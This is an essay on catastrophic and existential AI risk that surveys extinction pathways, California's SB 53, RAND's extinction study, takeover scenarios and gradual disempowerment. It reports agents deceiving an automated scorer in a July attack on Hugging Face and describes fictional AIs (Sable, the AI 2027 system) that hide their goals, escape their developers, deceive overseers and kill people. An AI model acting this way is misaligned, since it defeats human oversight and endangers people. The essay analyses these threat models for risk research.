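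Outsiders have so far relied heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations extensive access to its unreleased models and internal records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Their reports are still to come.

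## Human extinction and the collapse of civilisation

Nobody was hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI regained control of its agents, but many people who work on AI fear that a later system could kill everyone. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. The statement was one sentence long and didn't explain how extinction would happen. Chin (2025) finds in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people mostly discuss the danger this vaguely, and rarely set out the steps between current systems and a global catastrophe.

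### Four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause. In *malicious use*, somebody sets out to do harm with AI. In an *AI race*, companies or armies that fear falling behind deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions to them, although none wants the result. *Organisational risks* are accidents that combine human error and complicated technology, like those at Chernobyl and on the space shuttle Challenger. *Rogue AIs* are systems that people cannot control because the systems are far more intelligent.

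Hendrycks and colleagues give the cult Aum Shinrikyo as their example of malicious use. It attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to end the world but was far from having the means to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could give groups like this the means. They add that when many people have a dangerous tool, only one of them has to use it to cause harm.

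A single event can have several of these causes. In the July attack, the agents' cheating falls under rogue AI and OpenAI's weak isolation under organisational risk. Separating the causes is still useful because strict control works much better against some than others. Being able to always correct and stop a system protects well against rogue AI and some accidents. But an obedient system controlled by a cult would be dangerous because it would carry out the cult's orders.

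Chin compares the many competing ways of classifying these risks and calls the choice of categories fairly subjective. Chin's list covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. These categories are based mainly on the type of event. Hendrycks and colleagues use four categories based on cause, so a cyberattack could fall under any of them, depending on who or what started it.

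### What counts as a catastrophe in law

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

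The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Acting without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

This last clause covers loss of control only in combination with harm. A model that escaped onto a thousand servers and did nothing more would not meet the definition unless someone could foresee it contributing to deaths or damage on the required scale. The law also excludes some harms, such as those from lawful activity of the federal government. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage.

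A separate part of the law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These include a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack would not qualify under the injury clause but might under the deception clause, though lawyers could argue over whether agents that mislead an automated scorer are deceiving the developer.

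Fifty casualties is a low threshold for calling harm "catastrophic", since a bad nightclub fire can cause more. An earlier analysis by the same committee describes a draft that set the threshold at 100. Chin reserves the term for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Three million deaths, for example, would be 60,000 times the threshold of 50.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022, concerns events on a larger scale than California's SB 53 does. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) describe such risks as ones that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. SB 53's lower threshold makes sense for a law meant to catch trouble early, but a risk that is catastrophic under it need not have any connection with extinction.

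### Why a disaster need not end in extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. By this definition, a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Even if the last few people were too old or too scattered to have children, extinction would not yet have happened. Whether it followed would depend on biology and their remaining technology.

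In an *irreversible collapse*, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery in this sense doesn't require restoring what exists now, so survivors with farms, schools and growing towns might well have recovered even if they never again built an aeroplane. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether it can end. If societies were still poor and disorganised after 300 years, that would not prove they could never recover.

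Both outcomes are existential catastrophes, as is permanent disempowerment, which could happen without any disaster at all.

A severe disaster wouldn't necessarily cause extinction, because people live almost everywhere, in very different conditions. A failure of the world's electricity and banking would be ruinous in Singapore but would matter much less to a herder in Mongolia. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 people, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent.

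History also gives some reason to expect recovery. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the Black Death killed 200 million people, which they equate to four billion today. That is a high estimate, but even if it is right, the affected societies survived and eventually grew larger than before.

Past disasters, however, may be a poor guide to one caused by AI. Plagues and asteroid strikes end, but an AI system that was still running, and still had a use for the land or energy that survivors needed, could prevent them from rebuilding for as long as it lasted. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why later generations could never recover, and continued opposition from such a system would be one explanation. A collapse could also lead to extinction indirectly. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND researchers'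 warning that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

### The chain of barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain of steps from an AI failure to an existential outcome. Something could stop the process at each step, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nothing would. The table applies their chain to an invented case in which many countries let the same AI system decide what their farmers plant and how much fertiliser they buy.

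| Step | What happens in the invented case | What could stop it there |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating failure | The system has learned to maximise this year's harvest, whatever that does to the soil | Tests that simulate several years |
| Real-world effects | Farmers follow its advice, and the soil in some regions begins to fail | Farmers or officials who check the advice before acting on it |
| Spread | Soil fails in every country that uses the system | Different countries using different systems |
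| Failed intervention | Governments notice, but have no staff who can plan a season without the system | Trained planners, and a tested way to do without the system |
| Civilisation-scale catastrophe | Famine kills hundreds of millions of people, and some states collapse | Food reserves, and trade with unaffected countries |
| Failed recovery | The survivors can never restore enough farming to support a civilisation | Good soil elsewhere, stored seed, and people who know how to farm |

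The early steps of the case are much easier to believe than the last. Software with a badly chosen goal is common, and a famine is possible, but it is much harder to see why nobody anywhere would ever farm successfully again. Evidence for the early steps, such as the incidents of 2026, therefore does little to establish the last one, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own argument.

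They express part of this as a formula. If *p* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once that catastrophe has happened, the chance of an existential outcome by this route is

*p* × (1 − *Q*)

Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is one in ten, and people would avoid the worst outcome in 19 cases out of 20. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to the worst outcome is then 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 200. If people would avoid it only half the time, the chance is one in 20. These numbers are illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own. Their full formula adds a second term for existential outcomes that happen without a catastrophe, mainly a gradual and permanent loss of power.

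Under the formula, two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree greatly about the risk of extinction, because they disagree about *Q*. Governments can also reduce that risk without controlling AI any better, because food reserves and self-sufficient isolated communities raise *Q* whatever caused the disaster.

But barriers can fail together. Engineers trying to shut down a system, officials distributing food and communities trying to rebuild may all need the same electricity grid. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating such safeguards as independent. If six barriers each had a 50 per cent chance of failing independently, the chance of all six failing would be 1 in 64. If they all depended on one grid, they could all fail whenever the grid did.

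A barrier may also hold only by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a Soviet submarine that American warships dropped depth charges near during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The crew was out of radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. The two officers whose consent was needed to launch a nuclear torpedo both agreed to do it. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Proponents of strict control don't want humanity's survival to depend on a person like Arkhipov being in the right place, especially if an AI system acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

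### Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would not survive a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. Part of the book is a story about how this might happen. A company trains an AI called Sable, which ends up with goals that nobody chose and hides them. It copies itself outside the company's control, acquires money and computers, and recruits people, many of whom don't know who they are working for.

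Sable then causes a pandemic. The survivors need AI to find treatments and machines to replace the workers who died, so they give it more computing power and more of the economy. Eventually it becomes superintelligent, no longer needs people, and uses the planet for its own purposes, killing everyone, mostly as a by-product.

The last two steps of the chain are less of a problem here than in the farming case. In the story, recovery fails because the survivors rebuild the world with Sable's help, and so build what it needs to manage without them. Sable also has a reason not to kill everyone at once, since it would lose the people who keep its computers running.

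The weakest part of the scenario is its assumption that people fail to stop Sable. For a long time, Sable can run a worldwide conspiracy but still depends on power stations, hardware and employees that people could take away. The scenario requires that nobody connects the stolen money, the missing computing power and the strange employers during that period. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before they could cause people to lose control. Sable needs all of these abilities at once, on its first serious attempt.

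The incidents of 2026 provide evidence both for and against these warnings. The July agents left a long trail of messages, which careful conspirators would have avoided. But OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, even though the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow their story. They compare the situation to a game against a chess program much stronger than any human, where people can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. If they are right, finding a flaw in Sable's plan proves little, because a superintelligence would find a better plan.

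The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with equal pieces and that skill decides everything. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a beginner. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate capability from access, since a system may excel at mathematics or science and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. The comparison is therefore persuasive about a superintelligence that already has plenty of resources, but much less so about the earlier period when Sable has to acquire them, which is also when strict control would be most useful.

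### The catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a different way human control could fail. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and by late 2027 it has a system far better at that research than any person. Researchers find evidence that the system is misaligned and has been deceiving them. A committee must then decide whether to go back to an older, safer model or continue, with a Chinese rival only months behind.

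The scenario has an ending for each choice. In the catastrophic one, the committee decides to continue. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to the company. The successor makes itself indispensable to the American government and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that people mistake for a peace agreement. Both countries build enormous numbers of robots and factories under its direction. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with a biological attack, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

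In this story people see the danger in time, but intervention fails because they fear losing a race. That is politically believable, although OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after an escape far less alarming than the evidence in the story. A short pause is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than permanently giving up its best system, so OpenAI's pause is only weak evidence about what a real committee would do.

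The weakest step in *AI 2027* seems to be the spread of machines through the physical economy. The system can safely turn on people only when robots can run the mines, power stations and chip factories that it depends on, and repair one another. *AI 2027* allows a few years for this, arguing that a superintelligence would be very good at organising industry and that countries have converted their factories quickly in wartime. But wartime factories relied on trained workers, existing mines and many suppliers. If the conversion took 20 years, people would have much longer to notice that they were losing control, and the two AI systems would have to keep up their deception throughout.

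The authors have corrected the scenario's dates more than once. They explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for the key advances, not the year by which they thought those advances were more likely than not. Kokotajlo's own median estimate was already 2028 when the scenario came out. Critics found faults in the forecasting model behind the dates, and at the end of 2025 the authors published a new model that put full automation of programming some years later than the old one had.

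These corrections weaken the scenario as a forecast for a particular year. They affect the chain of barriers much less, because no step in it depends on the story beginning in 2027. A later start would help only if people used the extra time, for instance to learn how to detect a misaligned system or to agree with China on limits. Delay alone would not stop a committee from expecting to lose the race.

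### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, led a study that worked backwards from extinction. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they excluded any disaster that left survivors able to continue the species.

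*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, examines three threats commonly regarded as existential.

| Threat | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way | The world's arsenals could not reach or starve everyone |
| Engineered disease | They could not rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too |
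| Deliberate heating of the climate | Yes, in principle | It would take a huge industrial effort, which the AI would have to hide, and its role is unclear |

The climate result came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, according to Vermeer, but industry can produce gases with a far stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide. The Sociable quotes the researchers as calling this "a true extinction threat", and as admitting that they couldn't see how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

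They concluded that an AI would need to meet four conditions to succeed in any of these ways. It would have to aim to cause extinction. It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough. And it would have to keep working without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

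Vermeer writes in Scientific American that it would be "very hard" for an AI to cause human extinction, but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". He adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. The study is therefore less reassuring than its starting hypothesis. It is still quite good evidence against accidental extinction by these three means, and it identifies the abilities an AI would need to cause extinction.

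Both stories meet the study's requirements. Sable and the system in *AI 2027* deceive people, gain control of industry and wait until machines can maintain other machines. The requirement that the RAND researchers treat as a great obstacle would have been much easier to meet if they had assumed a world already full of capable robots.

The requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective is more questionable. The three threats in the study do require it, because reaching the last survivors would take careful planning. But an AI could also kill people as a by-product, as Sable does when it puts the planet to its own uses. The objective also wouldn't have to be a final goal, since an AI could remove people as a means to another goal.

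The Existential Risk Observatory criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods that people had already thought of. Its main complaint is that an AI could take control without killing many people and then cause extinction later, at any pace. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants.

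The comparison shows that conquest requires far fewer deaths than extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb other cities, and they expected to live under occupation. An AI that announced itself as a conqueror would need a comparable force, and it might meet more resistance if people believed it would eventually kill them. The occupation also ended after five years, with outside help. No such help would exist if AI systems controlled every country, so the example is too optimistic in that respect.

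A commenter on the post asked for a specific method that RAND had overlooked, since even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools. The reply was that a ruler with complete control can use almost any method, including ordering one part of a population to kill another. That answers the question about extinction but doesn't explain how the AI would gain complete control. On this view, most of the AI's difficulty would be in overcoming attempts to intervene, in the middle of the chain, and very little would be in the final step of killing everyone. RAND's researchers studied the final step most closely, so their findings and the Observatory's criticism are largely about different barriers.

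Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful warming gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. The first three are safeguards that act late in the chain of events leading to catastrophe, and they would be worth having even if no AI ever tried to harm people. They would do little against an AI that had already taken control of the governments responsible for them.

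### A swarm that takes over the internet

A catastrophe could be very severe and still fall far short of extinction. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that the essay came with a three-part plan and that Anthropic committed to the first part. Amodei's main example of the danger was the attack on Hugging Face.

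He worried that within 6 to 12 months, by some time between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one in July could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", though he did not predict that one would. Tom's Guide quotes the passage in *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over. He thought the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that it would grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards. His warning would hold if the agents became more capable but stayed about as misaligned.

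An attack of this size could exceed California's damage threshold hundreds of times over, and could also endanger lives. Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* mentions possible attacks on electricity grids, water, transport and banks.

Many security experts doubt that such a takeover is possible (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out that the internet consists of many separate networks, with equipment from different manufacturers and different operating systems. There is "no central switch to flip", and the internet's designers built it to survive the loss of any part. In the same article, John Thickstun of Cornell University argues that the agents would need enormous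 computing power. The chips are scarce, and he thinks that agents would need people's help to get many more of them.

Misra is probably right about the entire internet, but an attacker could do great harm with much less. In 2024 a cybersecurity company accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world with a faulty update to a single product. The internet's networks are diverse, but many organisations that use them depend on the same few suppliers. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and that an attack like the one on Hugging Face could happen on a bigger scale.

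Thickstun's point about computing power has a possible answer too. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, suggests in the Hürriyet article that an AI system could arrange to run on a cloud company's computers. It might pay for them itself, or its activity might go unnoticed on someone else's account. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, though the cloud company could still close the account once it found out. Such an escape would be a serious failure of containment, but a swarm would need far more computers to keep control of the internet while everyone tried to remove it.

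In the same article, Misra sides with those who see the July attack as an ordinary security failure. So does Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. But a more capable swarm that escaped through an equally careless mistake could still do great damage.

In Amodei's case, the barriers up to and including spread fail, and for a time intervention fails too. A civilisation-scale catastrophe would require much more, such as electricity and water supplies failing across many countries for months. Even then, people would probably recover. They could disconnect networks, replace infected machines and run essential services by hand, although the work would be slow and many people might die in the meantime. A persistent botnet would make recovery harder by reinfecting repaired machines, but it would not, by itself, control factories,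 fuel its own power stations or have a way to reach people who live without the internet.

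## Permanent disempowerment, lock-in and lasting suffering

Humanity could also lose control of its future without anyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as people losing both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines doesn't meet this definition by itself, because people may still be able to replace the machines. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain how ordinary delegation would become irreversible.

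### Three kinds of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI systems that gained power might disempower people.

The first is *domination*, in which a system has illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach also has power over the players, but Bales doesn't count this as domination because they consent to it and benefit from it. An AI system that ran a country's payments and froze the account of any official who tried to audit it would dominate those officials.

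*Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, making friends and finding something worth doing. If data centres outbid every farmer in a dry region for water, this would incapacitate the families who lived off the land, even if no machine gave them orders.

*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. In Bales's example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there without consulting anyone. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this would count as disempowerment, and many people would accept the arrangement.

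Bales also argues that even if AI systems gain power, it doesn't follow that people will lose it. Only power *over* others necessarily comes at their expense. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power *to* do things, such as money and technology, which one party can gain without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and her patients get healthier.

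A better argument needs a reason why machines would want power over people, or why their power to do things would leave people with less. A system might want power over people because their labour is useful or because they could switch it off. Bales points out that these reasons apply only to systems with abilities in a certain range. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one would have little use for their work and little to fear from them. Even a system within that range might do better by trading with people than by using force, just as countries often trade with one another.

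An AI system's power to do things would hurt people mainly if the system used up resources they needed. How much it used would depend on the scope of its goal. A stock-trading program that has to advise on one trade within the next minute needs very little, but one that has to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, so he considers the question unsettled.

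### The economy, culture and the state without human labour

Bales mostly sets aside the possibility that people could lose their power without any AI system trying to take it, which is the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also can't work without people, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and at least grudgingly willing to take part. They think the second reason matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

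In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent. A café sells coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because employers need their work. If machines did the work more cheaply, employers would stop paying most people, who would then have less influence over what the economy produced.

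Firms would have strong reasons to hand work and decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. An employer can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computers, while a person needs years of training. People would also prepare for the change before it came. If students expected machines to do a radiologist's job in ten years, fewer would train for it, and hospitals would then need the machines. Workers might get no warning from their wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

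Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose people direct 95 per cent of a country's spending and machines direct 5 per cent. People's spending grows by 2 per cent a year and the machines' by 20 per cent. After 30 years, people spend 81 per cent more than at the start, but they direct only about 13 per cent of the total. This is relative disempowerment, and it could feel like a golden age. It would become absolute if machines competed with people for land and energy. If that competition raised food and housing prices by 5 per cent a year, both would cost more than four times as much after 30 years, and many people could no longer afford them.

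The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to carry them. A religion that forbade eating would die out with its followers. Communities with very destructive customs also tended to lose out to others, which limited the harm a custom could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep an idea going however much it harmed the people who believed it.

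Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating. The case is therefore better evidence that machines can preserve a cultural pattern than that they can spread one without human help.

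States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed educated workers built schools, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this a substantial reason why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that fears this has a reason to treat the crowd better. Machines could supply the tax revenue, do the office work and police the streets. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states* as an example of what might follow. These states live largely off oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

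The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that governments neglect everyone they don't need. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Most rich countries also pay pensions to retired people, partly because retired people vote and everyone else hopes to retire. Good institutions can evidently outlast the economic conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and pensions depend on working-age people agreeing to pay for them. Neither case shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

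The three systems might not correct each other. If people lost their wages, the state could tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Influence between the systems can also make things worse, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes.

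In this account, the outcome could occur even if each machine does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

### Christiano's two failures and Russell's fading skills

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already rejected the popular picture of a malicious machine that takes everyone by surprise. In Sam Clarke's summary of the post, both of its scenarios begin with AI systems gradually becoming more capable and taking over important work such as law enforcement, manufacturing and running companies. At first the world looks wonderful, and most people are much richer.

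In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", developers can train a system only on what they can measure. A city might, for example, train its systems to reduce complaints. They would repair the roads at first, but later find it easier to persuade residents that the roads are fine. Complaints would keep falling while people lost track of what was really happening. In the second scenario, "going out with a bang", training also produces patterns of behaviour that expand a system's own influence. As in evolution, the patterns that are best at persisting survive, and they eventually dominate and cause a sudden breakdown.

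Some readers took this to be a story without violence. In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording hid the ending, in which AI systems control the armies and people can't fight back. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the second scenario. In the first, he expected that developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, and that these would go wrong in ways too complicated for people to follow. He added that the slow part might last only about a year before a takeover. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

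In an interview with NDTV, Stuart Russell described a slow way people could lose control to AI. In his example, an office worker teaches an AI system to do his job, and the same happens at every level of the company until the system runs it and no people are left. Governments and universities follow. As people do less thinking, their abilities fade, so they depend more on the machines and hand over even more work. Russell calls this a vicious cycle that leads in only one direction, to the "cognitive enfeeblement of the human race". He also described a fast route, in which machines come to see people as a threat and destroy them.

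People have lost many skills, such as shoeing horses and doing long division quickly, without losing control of their lives. Somebody usually kept each skill that mattered, and customers could judge the result without having the skill themselves. For example, people who can't build a bridge can still see whether one has collapsed. Russell's cycle becomes dangerous when nobody can tell whether the machines' work is good, because people then can't know when to take that work back.

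The three accounts describe much the same handover but give different causes for it, so the remedies differ. Better ways of training AI systems to do what people really want would help a great deal in Christiano's first scenario. They would do less about the incentives that worry Kulveit and colleagues, and they might make Russell's problem worse, because people would rely even more on machines that worked well.

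### Whether people could take power back

The obvious objection is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earned their own money, the notes argue, governments could tax away more than half of it and give it to people. The notes also argue that wealthy humans would remain the main customers for culture, and that most customers don't want ideas that harm them.

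The next question in the notes is how the disempowerment would reach the people at the top. Only a few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would know what was coming, and a group that small should be able to agree to prevent it. A slow problem also gives people time to understand it and respond. The guess in the notes is that everyone being disempowered, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. According to the notes, handing decisions to well-aligned systems could also be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

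This is a strong reply to the claim that *all* people would lose their power, but it is less reassuring for the majority. Even according to the notes, only a small fraction of people would own significant capital. Someone with no shares and no job would be in much the same position whether it was machines or shareholders that no longer needed her.

Defenders of the gradual account can point to competition and dependence in reply. Countries that limited AI to protect their citizens might fall behind countries that didn't, and the strongest economies would then be the ones where people had the least say. Ownership doesn't guarantee that people will keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that England's landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

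As people come to depend on AI, reversing course becomes harder every year. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it would be too late once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the systems could stop them from trying to change course. The first reason would hold even if the systems were entirely obedient.

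The first reason also weakens the hope of dealing with problems as they appear. Suppose that putting a country's hospitals, ports and electricity grid back under human management would cost 2 per cent of national income after five years of automation, 15 per cent after ten and 60 per cent after twenty, because fewer people would remember how to do it. If voters would never pay more than 15 per cent, they would have to act within ten years, probably while everything was going well. A country could slow this rise in cost by keeping enough trained people, but it would be paying for staff it didn't seem to need.

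The process might also not stay gradual for long. Shulman thinks halfway outcomes are unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would lose nearly everything. The notes make a similar point about millions of AI systems working on alignment. If that is right, slow disempowerment is mainly a period in which people either recover or become easy to overthrow. But to recover, people would have to want the better-aligned systems. The notes describe a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, in which customers prefer flattering systems to truthful ones and adopt beliefs that excuse the choice. The notes describe this version as more convincing than expected.

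### What would make lock-in last

Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or rulers can no longer be changed. It differs from disempowerment because some people might still be in charge. For example, a dictator who used obedient machines to make his rule permanent would hold all the power.

No regime has lasted for ever. Rulers die and their successors want something different, soldiers and officials change sides, rebels or foreign armies win, and children reject what their parents believed. Advanced AI could weaken each of these causes of change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that computers could store a detailed description of somebody's values without error, and that AI systems could go on enforcing it for millions of years. An AI system doesn't have to grow old, and a damaged one can be restored from a copy. Kulveit and colleagues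 add that machines with wide powers of surveillance might detect and stop unrest before it could put any pressure on a government.

Lock-in would also have to cover the whole world, or at least every place strong enough to interfere. A locked-in country with free and powerful neighbours could still lose a war or watch its citizens leave. Something unforeseen, such as a natural disaster or a flaw in the enforcing systems, might also end the lock-in. People who claim that lock-in would last for millions of years have to assume that the systems could handle every kind of surprise without anyone changing their purpose.

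Values could be locked in without a tyrant. In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that AI systems with fixed values might cooperate or merge more easily, so their owners would have an incentive to fix those values early. People might also fix their systems' values to stop others from manipulating them. The fixed values could be a poor match for what people would have wanted after more thought. If Europeans in 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, they would probably have made slavery permanent too, and many would have believed they were protecting civilisation.

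Some people would welcome limited lock-in, such as a permanent ban on torture. Constitutions make certain rights hard to remove, but they can be amended. Lock-in becomes more dangerous as more things are fixed and mistakes become harder to correct. The same concern about correcting mistakes supports keeping AI systems open to change.

### Suffering on a vast scale

A locked-in world could be pleasant, dull or terrible. Suffering risks, or *s-risks*, are risks of suffering on a far greater scale than any so far. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor brought them into the debate about AI in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They argued that these risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that a superintelligence could cause such suffering or help prevent it. David Althaus and Gloor had already argued in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical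 Suffering* that civilisation could multiply suffering if it spread through space, and that very few people were working to prevent this.

The potential scale of the suffering rests mainly on the assumptions that a civilisation might expand far beyond the Earth and that computers could run minds that feel pain, perhaps in enormous numbers. Writers describe several ways such suffering could come about.

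Suffering could be a by-product of an AI system pursuing its goal. Farmers keep tens of billions of animals a year, many in miserable conditions, to produce meat cheaply rather than out of malice. A powerful AI system might similarly run huge numbers of simulated minds for research, or build workers that could suffer, if this served its goal and the goal did not include their welfare.

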